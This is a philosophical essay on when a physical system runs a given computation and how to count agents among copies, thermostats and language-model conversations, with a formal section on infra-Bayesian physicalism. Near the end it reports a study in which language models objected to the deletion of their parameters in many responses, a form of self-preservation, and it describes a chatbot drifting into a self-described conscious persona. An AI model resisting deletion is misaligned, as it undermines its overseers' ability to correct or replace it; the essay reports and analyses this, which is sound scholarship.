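The last two lines are De Morgan's laws. For example, "A and B" is false exactly when A is false or B is false. Swapping the digits therefore leaves NOT as it was and turns AND into OR and OR into AND. For a structuralist who accepts that nothing distinguishes AND from OR, 0 and 1 then play the same role. If things that play the same role are identical, then 0 = 1, there is only one digit, and binary computation is impossible. Dewhurst avoids this conclusion because he identifies digits by their voltages, but Doherty points out that he then can't explain how the same digit could exist in another material.

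The proof is less general than it sounds. A swap that preserves a structure normally has to leave every operation unchanged, but this one exchanges two of them. In Sprevak's gate, one input of 0 volts is enough to make the output 0, while one input of 5 volts isn't enough to make it 5. We can therefore tell the digits apart without referring to any material. They are indistinguishable only if the whole system is symmetrical, with matching gates that can be swapped along with the digits.

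The heater controller is symmetrical in this way. If we swap COLD with WARM, IDLE with HEAT and ON with OFF throughout its table, the first row trades places with the fourth and the second with the third, so the table has the same rows as before. Only the names distinguish HEAT from IDLE in the table. A longer table would rarely have this symmetry.

In *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, Doherty and Dewhurst (2022) answer Doherty's earlier proof by rejecting the principle that things with all the same properties must be identical. Their example is the pair of numbers i and −i, whose squares are both −1. Swapping them preserves every sum and product of complex numbers, so no fact about addition or multiplication distinguishes them, but there are still two. The mathematician David Hilbert held that consistent axioms are enough to establish that a structure exists. On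 this view, if the axioms require two square roots of −1, then there are two. Similarly, a model of binary computation requires two digits, and any physical system that implements the model must have two, even if it doesn't matter which is which.

Doherty and Dewhurst illustrate the result with two engineers. One is building a computer and can choose which gate to call AND, as long as she labels everything else consistently. The other is studying a machine somebody else built. Once she has found two gates that mirror each other, she can call either one AND, and the other is then OR. They hold that she has nothing else to discover.

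This is a convincing answer to the proof, since the two sides of an isosceles triangle also match perfectly without being the same side. It also makes the indeterminacy of Sprevak's gate look harmless. But it is only about labels, so it doesn't settle whether the second engineer should group medium with low or with high. Doherty and Dewhurst acknowledge that systems with more than two digits need separate treatment.

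### Whether the surroundings decide

In *Computation without Representation* (2008), Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that the three-range gate runs more than one automaton and that something outside the gate determines which one matters. But he thinks the gate's causal connections to its surroundings can settle this without content. Those surroundings might be a keyboard and screen for a computer, or sense organs and muscles for a brain.

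Suppose the gate controls an arm that moves when the output is high and stays still when it is medium or low. The arm groups medium with low, so the gate computes AND. Shagrir replies that the arm can have the same problem as the gate. If a high output produces a large movement and a medium output produces a smaller one, someone still has to decide whether the smaller movement counts as moving. The arm's effects on more distant objects may not settle this. If only the large movement reaches the apples, that seems to favour AND, but the smaller movement may turn out to reach the small apples. Shagrir says that Hemmo and Shenker have argued that this search for an external fact never ends.

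Shagrir also describes a case in which content and function support different descriptions of the gate. A low output represents apples, and medium and high outputs both represent oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high. We have to describe the gate as OR to explain how the system sorts fruit, and as AND to explain when the arm moves. Shagrir thinks the computation is OR, because scientists use computational theories to explain tasks that involve content, such as detecting the edges of objects in an image. But the example shows only that each description explains something the other doesn't. Someone who accepts that the gate runs both programs can use both explanations.

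In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2025), Fresco, Artiga and Wolf try to improve on Piccinini's answer, which they agree can't handle Shagrir's cases. They propose that when several functions could identify a computation, the function closest to the system identifies it, whether or not describing that function requires looking outside the system. Curtis-Trudel holds that the answer depends on a labelling scheme, so the gate computes AND under one scheme and OR under another.

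Piccinini's and Shagrir's answers have more in common than they appear to. If a state's content depends on what causes it and what it causes, then content is a fact about the system's surroundings. Shagrir accepts this, because he claims only that content helps determine which computation a system performs, not that content has no explanation. On both views, two physically identical brains could perform different computations because they were connected to different bodies or lived in different places. Hemmo and Shenker, in *Is the mind in the brain in contemporary computational neuroscience?*, likewise argue that the physics of the brain can't solve the problem of multiple computations within the computational theory of mind. This is compatible with physicalism, since the body and the surroundings are physical too, but it means that a complete physical description of a brain might not be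 enough to identify the agent.

### Whether one brain could be two agents

In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir argued that Chalmers's theory of implementation and the laws of nature both allow a system to run two complicated automata at once, each of which is enough for a mind. Such a system would have two entire minds. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, he extended the argument to the other available theories of implementation.

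One machine can run two programs without anything strange happening, as Chalmers's desk computer did with a text editor and a clock. But those programs mostly use different parts of the machine, or the same parts at different times. In Shagrir's case, the two minds would share every part at every moment. Neither could act without the other, because any voltage that moved the arm would be part of both minds' activity. If both were agents, one movement would be two actions, perhaps with different goals.

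Shagrir thinks this result undermines the assumption that minds supervene on physical facts, because the two minds would differ while sharing all of their brain's physical properties. A computationalist can answer that supervenience still holds between whole systems, since any exact copy of the brain in the same surroundings would have the same two minds. Shagrir also raises problems about knowledge, which are harder for the computationalist to answer. Someone who had found one agent's program in a brain would have no guarantee that it was the only one there.

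It is less clear that the second automaton would be an agent. Shagrir shows that someone could build a system that runs a given automaton and a second one of the same size, but not that the builder can freely choose the second. Moving the threshold in his adder gives a pair of OR gates, which can't add. Regrouping the voltages in a machine that ran a person's program might likewise give a program that did nothing useful. To build a brain with two agents, an engineer would have to make both groupings yield agents, and nobody has described such a system in detail.

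A third gate of Shagrir's suggests a simpler case. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND whether medium counts as 0, as it does with the higher threshold, or as 1, as it does with the lower one. When both inputs are medium, the two descriptions therefore give the same program but different current states. If a whole agent were built from such gates, there could be two agents that ran one program and disagreed about what they had just seen. Whether they would count as two is part of the wider problem of how to count copies.

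### A goal and its opposite

Swapping labels might seem to reverse an agent's goals as easily as it turns AND into OR. The thermostat switches the heater on in cold air and off in warm air, so its goal seems to be to keep the room warm. But suppose its goal is to keep the room cold, it mistakes cold air for warm air and warm air for cold, and it believes the heater cools the room. It would still switch the heater on in cold air, which it would take to be too warm, and off in warm air, which it would take to be cold enough.

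The controller's table can't exclude the second interpretation, because swapping all of its labels leaves the table the same. McGregor and colleagues' formal version of the intentional stance can't exclude it either, since it allows a system's beliefs to be completely false. Dennett could reject it, because he assumes that a system believes the truths its experience has made available. Piccinini could also reject it, because the heater in fact warms the air. So there are good reasons to say that the thermostat's goal is a warm room, but they all depend on its connection to the room.

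Agents with a more complicated organisation are harder to reinterpret as having the opposite goal. A robot might assign a voltage to each of its options and carry out the one with the highest voltage. Functionalists define a preference by its effects on choice, so on their view the robot prefers that option. Calling the voltage a measure of badness doesn't create a second agent that always does what it considers worst. What the options are about can still vary. The robot's preferred option might be to open a window or to close it, depending on how its motors are connected.

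### MacAskill's two calculators

Functional decision theory advises an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of every system that runs her decision function, so it depends on facts about which systems run the same function. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there are no such facts. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that works identically, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. When the ordinary calculator displays 7,336, for example, the foreign one displays −7,336.

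If a minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country, they run the same algorithm and write the answer differently. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and that no deeper fact makes one interpretation correct.

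MacAskill applies this to Newcomb's problem, in a case where the predictor made the prediction by simulating the agent. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take only the closed box if the simulation ran her algorithm, and both boxes if it ran a different one. But which algorithm it ran depends on how we interpret its symbols. He adds that if a system can run many algorithms at once, part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. To imagine her algorithm giving a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

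Defenders of functional decision theory have replied that they need facts about which algorithm a system runs for other reasons too. If suffering depends on computation, for example, whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes. Someone who denies that there is any fact about what a brain computes can't hold a computational theory of mind. This reply shows that the problem isn't peculiar to functional decision theory, but needing such facts is no evidence that they exist. These defenders also agree that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of computation, and that such an account shouldn't allow most physical processes to run a great many algorithms at once.

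In a 2026 online debate, a critic of functional decision theory repeated MacAskill's objection about the calculators. The critic added that the theory can't just check whether two systems always give matching outputs, because it is supposed to ignore mere correlations, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion example.

One defender answered that the two calculators run the same algorithm in the sense that matters, because anyone who knows what one displays can work out what the other displays. He imagined a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose programs are written in two languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. Each twin can prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does. Each can therefore infer that if she cooperates, her twin does too, without deciding whether the two programs are "really"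 the same. The defender admitted that the test is useful only for programs that are hard enough to run that knowing another system's output saves work. This limit doesn't affect an agent who is still deciding, since she doesn't yet know her own output.

This answer works well for the minus sign. The relation between the two displays is the same whichever interpretation we choose, and it follows from how the calculators work, unlike the correlation between smoking and cancer. The answer is less helpful with Shagrir's three-range gate, where the output under one description doesn't always determine the output under the other. If the gate gives 0 as an AND gate, its voltage is low or medium, so as an OR gate it could be giving 0 or 1. An agent whose twin's decision came from such a gate would have to know which voltages make the twin cooperate. She could find that out from how the gate is connected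 to the twin's hand, because the payoffs depend on which button the twin presses.

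## Whether copies of a computation are one agent or many

Two machines running the same program contain one agent if an agent is a program, and two if an agent is a single run of that program. The distinction matters little for thermostats, but it would matter a lot to anyone who could copy their own brain. It already affects how philosophers count the agents in a chatbot that holds thousands of conversations at once.

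### Reasons to count programs

Nate Soares, one of the developers of functional decision theory, thinks that the word "you" refers to a pattern and that exact copies of a person share it. Suppose a woman and her exact physical duplicate sit in identical rooms and will see the same things for the next hour. Soares says that neither the physical facts about the two rooms nor any further fact makes one of them the real her, so when she says "I", the word refers to both. On his view, they become different people only when they see different things.

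Soares applies this only to complete copies. Two ordinary people may share the few steps of reasoning that settle a simple dilemma, as the twins in the prisoner's dilemma do, and still draw quite different pictures if asked. In such cases, he says the shared procedure governs both people and neither controls the other. So a decision procedure can run in many more places than any one person does.

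The symmetry between the rooms is a good reason to deny that one copy is the real one, but it doesn't show that there is only one agent. Two identical marbles in identical boxes are just as symmetrical, and there are still two marbles. Soares accepts that the dispute may come down to how people define "you", but he would argue that his definition is coherent and is the best way to keep using the word.

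Vanessa Kosoy reaches a similar count by considering what an agent might value. She works on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory in which an agent's goals can depend on which computations are running. She says that two exact copies count the same as one in this theory, just as repeating an element doesn't change a set. If P is the only program running, the set of running programs is {P} whether one machine runs it or two, because {P, P} = {P}. Kosoy allows an exception when the copies are parts of a larger computation, such as two copies of a chess program playing each other.

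Kosoy's statement follows from a choice about what to value. Someone who cared how many times a program ran would use a list instead of a set, because the list [P, P] is longer than [P].

### Reasons to count runs

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider objects to the popular idea that the mind is the brain's software. She argues that a program is abstract, like an equation, and causes nothing, so a mind can at most be something that runs a program. The same objection applies to agents.

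Soares avoids this objection because he says that "you" refers to everything that runs your algorithm, not to an abstract object, and those bodies have locations and effects. But he still has to explain what happens when the copies diverge. Suppose that two houses, A and B, have thermostats running the two-state heater controller, and that we count a thermostat as an agent. Both thermostats start in IDLE and receive a COLD reading. Someone then lights a fire in house B, so its next reading is WARM. After the fire goes out, both houses are cold again.

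| Reading | House A | House B | Program alone | Program and current state | Program and history | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COLD, goes to HEAT | COLD, goes to HEAT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | COLD, stays in HEAT | WARM, goes to IDLE | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | COLD, stays in HEAT | COLD, goes to HEAT | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the agent is the program alone, all the copies are one agent. This is hard to accept when applied to people, because two newborns whose brains ran the same learning program would remain a single agent for life, even if they grew up on different continents. Soares avoids this by counting what someone has seen as part of the agent. The copies are then one agent after the first reading and two after the second.

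After the third reading, both thermostats are in exactly the same state, because the controller keeps no record of earlier readings. The two agents have merged if only the current state counts, but there are still two if the whole history counts, even though nothing inside either thermostat records the difference.

If we count runs, there are two agents at every step, and the number of agents in house A doesn't depend on house B. On Soares's view, lighting a fire in one house gives the other an agent of its own, although nothing in the other house has changed. This is odd but coherent, since the number of different books in a library can also change when someone writes in one of two identical copies.

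### Duplicated brains

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) asks a similar question about experiences. If two brains are in identical physical states, are there two experiences or one experience with two physical bases? He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and he leaves open how many persons there are.

Bostrom argues for Duplication partly from ethics. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no objection to doing it. In an infinite universe, which he thinks ours probably is, chance processes would produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause or prevent any pain.

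He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. If space is filled with radiation at 2.7 kelvin, some observers in an infinite universe will still measure 3.1 kelvin because their instruments fail. Normally we can say that such observers are rare, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence of the true temperature. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of reading either 2.7 or 3.1 occurs once, and the mistaken readings are no longer rare.

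Both arguments have counterparts for agents. If agents are programs and the universe is infinite, nobody can create an agent or destroy one, because every program that can run is already running somewhere. A defender of the program view could reply that we should care about how many times each agent runs rather than how many agents there are. This reply avoids the unwelcome conclusions, but it gives runs most of the importance that people normally attach to agents.

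Bostrom adds that, under Unification, a brain could suddenly stop producing experience because it had entered a state that some distant brain was in long ago. This is his weakest argument, because someone who accepts Unification can say that both brains produce the one experience, just as two pillars can hold up one roof.

### Thick wires and gradual splitting

If two computers running the same computation contain two minds, a single computer that engineers slowly split in half must at some point go from containing one mind to containing two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that simulates a mind and its surroundings. In each wire, the engineers find a lengthwise plane that no current happens to cross, slide a thin sheet of insulation into it, and then move the two halves of the computer far apart.

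Bostrom concludes that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because picking out a plane changes nothing physical and moving the insulated halves apart changes only the distance between them. Once the insulation is in, current can no longer get around a blockage in the upper half of a wire by flowing through the lower half, and each half would respond separately to its own inputs.

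By this test, a computer with wires twice as thick contains one mind, because the extra copper can't do anything independently. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that two versions of someone's brain deserve equal moral weight if that person couldn't tell from the inside which one they were. Since a mind can't feel how thick its wires are, this principle also favours treating the thick and thin computers alike. But it compares one mind with another, so it doesn't settle whether two insulated halves matter twice as much as one whole.

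The insulation test suits agents particularly well, since two agents should at least be able to do different things. It also provides the rule that the run view needs for deciding when one run becomes two. On Soares's view, inserting the insulation does not change the number of agents until the two halves receive different inputs.

The engineers could also insulate one component at a time. If they double every logic gate but join each pair's outputs before the next gate, they do not create a second mind, because a single gate is too simple to have experiences. As they lengthen the stretches of circuit that run separately before their outputs are joined, some stretches become complex enough to produce experiences by themselves, so the second mind appears piece by piece.

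Bostrom treats leaky insulation as a device that lets signals through at random, and compares it to a computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each gate gives the correct output 99% of the time. A run of a thousand operations then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of matching the program perfectly. Bostrom finds it implausible that some exact level of reliability separates running the program from merely imitating it by luck. He concludes that there can be a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind, which would feel no different from a whole one. If that mind were in pain, there would be less pain than in a whole mind, in the same sense that one person's headache is less pain than two people's identical headaches.

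This gives him a reply to Chalmers's argument that Joe's experiences can't fade as chips replace his neurons. The quantity of Joe's experience could fall while the red he sees stayed just as bright, so he wouldn't be mistaken about anything.

Fractions are less useful for counting agents. A computer that follows its program by luck is better described as one unreliable agent than as 0.85 of a reliable one, because it often fails to do what its goals require, at a rate that can be measured over enough runs. When the insulation leaks, the two halves are partly independent, and there may be no exact answer to whether they are one agent or two. Bostrom mentions this possibility for minds too, but thinks a fraction would describe such cases more precisely.

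### Counting the agents in a language model

A language model is a program that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Companies run the same model on many computers and use it for many separate conversations. Chalmers argued in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that the things people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether they have real beliefs and desires. He also asked what these quasi-agents are.

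Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. This omission matters more in an account of conscious minds than in an account of agents.

Suppose Mia and Tom each talk to a chatbot that uses model M. Mia's conversation starts on server 1 and moves to server 2. Later, her questions lead the chatbot to drop its usual persona, or character, of a helpful assistant and describe itself as a conscious being. Tom's conversation stays on server 1, but halfway through, the company switches it to model N. Chalmers discusses most of the ways to count the agents, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) develops two that depend on personas.

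| View | What counts as one agent | Agents in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A program with its learned parameters | 2: M and N |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running a model | 3: server 1 with M, server 2 with M, server 1 with N |
| Virtual instance | A model in one conversation | 3: M with Mia, M with Tom, N with Tom |
| Thread | A whole conversation | 2: Mia's and Tom's |
| Instance-persona | One persona within a virtual instance | 4: two with Mia, two with Tom |
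| Model-persona | One persona of a model, in all its conversations | 3: M's assistant, M's conscious character, N's assistant |

Chalmers rejects the model partly because it is abstract, a reason much like Schneider's. He adds that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. He rejects physical instances because one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations. He prefers threads to virtual instances because a thread survives a change of model. He compares such virtual objects to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though computers in several places may maintain it.

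A thread is neither a program nor a run of one program. Tom's chatbot remains the same agent after the switch from M to N because N continues the conversation that M began. A computationalist can accept this, but needs one principle for what makes something an agent and another for what makes it the same agent as before.

Sharing hardware raises a problem like Bostrom's. Processors often interleave the calculations for many conversations. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, finds it coherent to say either that many minds can share one cluster of processors or that the cluster contains at most one, and sees no clear way to decide. Bostrom's test favours counting many agents, provided that changing what Mia types would not change Tom's replies.

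The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that the character in a conversation is a persisting mind. Keeling and Street (2026) explain that he does so because several models may help simulate one character. Birch also thinks the steps of a conversation have too little in common psychologically, since only the transcript and the similarity of the models' parameters connect them.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more than the transcript. As it processes each piece of text, it stores lists of numbers that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st piece of text draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier pieces. Some of this stored information resembles an intention. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and this representation guided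 the words leading up to "rabbit".

A different model can't use these stored numbers. It has to reread the transcript and compute its own, and it might choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that Tom talked to two minds in succession, and they prefer virtual instances to threads. When a conversation moves to a new server running the same model, the new server usually rereads the transcript too, but it computes almost the same numbers.

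This last point partly supports Birch. If the same model can rebuild its states from the transcript, the transcript and the parameters already contained nearly everything needed to produce them. But an experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows that the stored states can affect a model's answers independently of the text. In a conversation where a model had come to describe itself as conscious, they left the text unchanged but shifted the stored states for the model's own words slightly towards the assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The original model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. So the connection Birch overlooked is real within an uninterrupted run, although a server that rebuilt the states from the transcript would presumably lose the edit.

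Beckmann and Butlin consider treating each persona as a separate mind because a change of persona can completely change a chatbot's apparent goals. The instance-persona view counts each persona within a conversation as a separate mind. The main objection is that a new persona can still draw on states formed under the old one, and people usually say that someone whose character changes after a brain injury is still the same person. The model-persona view counts a persona as one mind across a model's conversations. It has the opposite problem, because it unites conversations that share no memories. If two users told the same persona contradictory things, one mind would believe both. This view also requires personas to have clear boundaries, for which there is only partial evidence so far.

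*Position* (2025) is more sceptical. It considers an agent that consists only of repeated calls to a model, without memory or tools, and argues that nobody can determine whether two queries reached the same agent or two instantiations. The company's records could show which server and model answered each query, but whether a change of server makes a new agent depends on how "agent" is defined.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a single correct count. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt 2026) proposes four levels at which to count language models, partly by analogy with ordinary software. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's boundary can be coherently drawn around the instance, the model or the persona. The lack of a single correct count is easier to accept for agents than for conscious minds. A company that wants to correct a harmful goal may need to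 change the model, whereas someone who wants to know what the chatbot is trying to do for Tom needs to look at Tom's conversation.

Asking the chatbot wouldn't settle the matter, because training can change the answer. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models learned that they were their parameters, and others that they were their parameters together with their tools, so that anything with the same parameters and tools was also them. The second group objected to the deletion of their parameters in 19–70% of responses. Four of the five models tested objected less often when they had learned to identify with their parameters and tools than when they had learned to identify with their parameters alone.

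## A mathematical definition of which programs the physical world runs

Philosophers who define implementation usually start with a machine and ask which programs it runs. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead asked how a reasoner that is itself a program could locate itself in the world that physics describes. Their 2021 theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, includes an exact rule for which facts about programs a physical world determines. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

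### The cost of locating oneself in physics

Most mathematical models of a learning agent assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. The agent receives observations and chooses actions, and its hypotheses are rules for predicting observations. Kosoy and Appel call such an agent Cartesian. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter ones, following Occam's razor.

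The laws of physics describe things like quantum fields, not what a camera shows when it turns two degrees to the right, so they are not hypotheses of this kind. A Cartesian agent therefore has to add bridge rules, which specify where it is in the physical world and how the matter there produces its observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Kosoy argues that these rules are so complicated that a preference for simple hypotheses stops working properly.

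Her example is an AI whose camera goes black because someone has thrown a towel over it. A Cartesian agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because "all pixels are black" is a short phrase in the language of observations and adds little to the length of the ordinary hypothesis. The same condition is very complicated to state in the language of physics, since the description has to single out one camera from everything else in the universe.

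A Cartesian agent also can't treat its own existence as evidence. The theory of evolution is more credible because it explains why biologists exist. But a Cartesian agent's hypotheses only predict its observations and take its existence for granted, so it can't favour a hypothesis for explaining why it exists.

Kosoy and Appel argue that a few thousand extra bits of bridge rules can matter, even if an ideal learner would overcome them after a modest number of mistakes, because each bit can hinder a practical learner far more. For example, someone who is guessing a password of n binary digits, and learns only whether each guess is right, may need 2ⁿ attempts, so ten more digits make the task about a thousand times longer. However, Kosoy and Appel have not proved that agents of their own kind learn faster.

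In the proposed alternative, the agent describes the world from nobody's point of view, then searches that description for places where its own source code is running. If the code is running with the input "red room", the agent should expect to see a red room. The search requires an exact definition of what it means for the world to run a program with a given input.

### Computational universes and physical states

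Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe is a complete list of what each program in R outputs, and Γ is the set of all such lists:

Γ = Σ^R

Two programs that each output 0 or 1 have four possible lists of outputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one list is correct, but a reasoner who hasn't done the calculations doesn't know which. A program has a separate entry for each input, so the heater controller has one entry for COLD and another for WARM. Even a program that never halts gets an entry, which does no harm because no observation could contradict it.

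Φ is the set of possible physical states, or of possible histories of the whole world. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one hypothesis may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. Someone who types a long multiplication into a calculator knows neither the answer nor what the screen will show, but knows that the two will match. Separate beliefs about the answer and the screen would leave out this connection, and the connection shows that the calculator is doing the multiplication.

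Θ is a set of probability distributions, so it expresses Knightian uncertainty, where no single distribution is warranted. A reasoner with this belief judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. Kosoy's general reason for using sets is that an agent can't hold a complete description of a world that contains it, so none of its exact hypotheses will be true.

She illustrates the danger with someone who sees one bit a day. The even-day bits follow a pattern, and the person assumes that the odd-day bits are like tosses of a fair coin. If two thirds of the odd-day bits are zeros, this mistake can stop the person from ever learning the even-day pattern. Starting with a set that allows any behaviour on odd days avoids the problem.

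The members of Θ are contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. Any mixture of two members of Θ must also be a member, as must any contribution that is smaller than a member everywhere. This flexibility is needed because the next step discards some of the weight.

### The bridge transform

To say which programs are running, Kosoy and Appel add the set 2^Γ, which contains every subset of Γ. A subset α contains the lists of outputs that the physical world leaves open. If every list in α gives 63 as the result of 7 × 9, the world determines the result, and the program that multiplies 7 by 9 is running, or realised. If the lists disagree, nothing in the world depends on the result. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, points out that this second case is demanding, because it requires that nobody has ever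 typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

The world can also settle how the outputs of two programs are related without settling either output. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when the two programs have the same output. When the lamp is on, α is {00, 11}, so the world settles that the outputs match but not what they are.

The bridge transform turns a belief about Γ × Φ into a belief about Γ × 2^Γ × Φ. Each possibility is now a triple (y, α, x), where y is the list of actual outputs, α is the set of lists that the world leaves open, and x is the physical state. The transformed belief Br(Θ) contains a contribution θ if and only if θ meets two conditions:

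1. supp θ ⊆ {(y, α, x) : y ∈ α}
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr[χ · (s × id × id)∗θ] ∈ Θ

The first condition says that θ gives weight only to triples in which the actual outputs are among those the world leaves open. The second condition is a test with three steps. First, s(y) replaces the outputs y in every triple, while α and x stay the same. Next, multiplying by χ discards the weight on any triple in which s(y) is not in α. Finally, pr drops α. The remaining contribution must belong to the original hypothesis Θ.

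The idea behind the test is that if the world leaves a fact open, we can change that fact without changing anything physical. The original hypothesis must then allow the same physical states to go with the new outputs. Kosoy and Appel prove that forgetting α in Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ, so the transform adds no claims about physics or about what programs output.

Like Chalmers, Kosoy and Appel rely on what would have happened in other circumstances. Chalmers asks what a thermostat would have done if the air had been warmer, whereas Kosoy and Appel keep the air as it is and ask whether the current would have been different if the controller's output for COLD had been OFF. On a night that stays cold, the current can depend on the output for COLD but not on the output for WARM, so the thermostat runs the controller only on the input COLD. If the thermostat's contact has welded shut, current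 flows whatever the controller's output is, so the thermostat doesn't run the controller at all.

Kosoy and Appel use Knightian uncertainty to handle the logically impossible worlds that cause problems for functional decision theory. To suppose that an output is 0, the reasoner keeps only the members of Θ that give no weight to any other output. The reasoner doesn't have to imagine a world it knows to be impossible, but this works only as long as its hypothesis leaves the output undetermined.

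### One program and a lamp

The simplest case has one program, with output 0 or 1, and one lamp. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if the output is 1, and that the reasoner has no idea which output is correct. The program is unrealised if α is {0, 1}.

Let u be the weight that θ gives to the program being unrealised with the lamp on, and let v be the weight it gives to the program being unrealised with the lamp off. First let s be the function that changes every output to 0. All of this weight remains, because 0 belongs to {0, 1}. The result must belong to Θ, so u is at most 0.9 and v is at most 0.1. Now let s be the function that changes every output to 1. By the same reasoning, u is at most 0.2 and v is at most 0.8. Both limits apply, so u ≤ 0.2 and v ≤ 0.1, and the program is unrealised with probability at most 0.3.

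| Output | Lamp | Probability given the output | Part that can be unrealised | Part that must be realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0 | Off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | On | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | Off | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In general, let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions over physical states for the two outputs. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ Σ |p₀(x) − p₁(x)|,

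and the greatest possible probability that the program is unrealised is 1 − d. For the lamp, d = ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7.

A simple machine could produce these probabilities. 70% of the time, it runs the program and turns the lamp on for 0 or off for 1. Otherwise it ignores the program and turns the lamp on with probability 2/3. The lamp is then on with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 if the output is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that no machine of this kind could produce these probabilities while running the program less than 70% of the time.

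The example also shows why the theory needs Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the reasoner is certain that the output is 0 and that the lamp ignores the program. Changing the output to 1 then always gives a contribution outside Θ, so no weight can go to the program being unrealised. The program therefore counts as running even though the lamp has nothing to do with it. This is why Kosoy says that the universe always counts as running 2 + 2.

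A single distribution that spreads its probability over several outputs does little better. If a program has a thousand equally likely outputs, the probability that the world leaves its output entirely open is at most 1 in 1,000, again even if nothing physical depends on the program. A set of distributions that includes certainty about each output and every mixture avoids this problem, because the test can then move all the probability from one output to another.

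An agent can apply the same test to its own source code G. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the world depends on which hand G raises when given the input "red room". If the world also depends on what G does in a green room, the hypothesis predicts that both experiences occur. Exact copies of G count once, because α doesn't record how many there are.

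The agent then chooses a policy by comparing what would happen if G followed each one. But somebody could simulate the agent waking up with memories of things that never happened, and an agent that always had to allow for this could never learn from experience. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for its action on a history only if the world also ran G at every earlier stage of that history. Sleep doesn't break the sequence, because the observations and actions only need to continue from where they stopped.

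### How realised programs are related

If the outputs of two programs determine each other, a system that runs one program also runs the other. MacAskill's two calculators, whose displays differ only in the minus sign, are an example. If a hypothesis allows only lists in which one program's output is minus the other's, any set α that determines one output also determines the other. Each calculator therefore runs both programs. The bridge transform gives this result without specifying what a minus sign means.

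Ogren also proves that if the world runs program P exactly when program Q outputs 0, and Q has only two possible outputs, then the world must run Q as well. A good definition should imply this, since a machine can't make P depend on Q's output without determining that output.

Kosoy and Appel also check their theory against the Cartesian one. If the world has a clean boundary between agent and environment, and contains no simulations of the agent apart from its actual history, the bridge transform gives the correct result that the agent's program is realised on exactly the histories that occur.

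The transform depends on what information the physical state contains. Suppose the state is a single bit. Under one hypothesis the bit equals the program's output, and under another it is always the opposite, so the program is running under both. But if the two hypotheses are mixed half and half, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the output is, and the program may not be running. If the physical state also records which relation holds, it again determines the output.

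A physical difference can be enough for a program to be fully realised, however hard the difference is to detect. Suppose a lamp has brightness 0.5 if a program outputs 0 and brightness 0.5 + 1/n if it outputs 1. The program is fully realised even if n is a trillion, because the two brightnesses still differ. If the difference vanishes, the program can jump from fully realised to completely unrealised. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform has no such jumps when all the sets are finite, but acknowledge that they occur when a physical quantity can vary continuously.

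### Why more computation could never be worse

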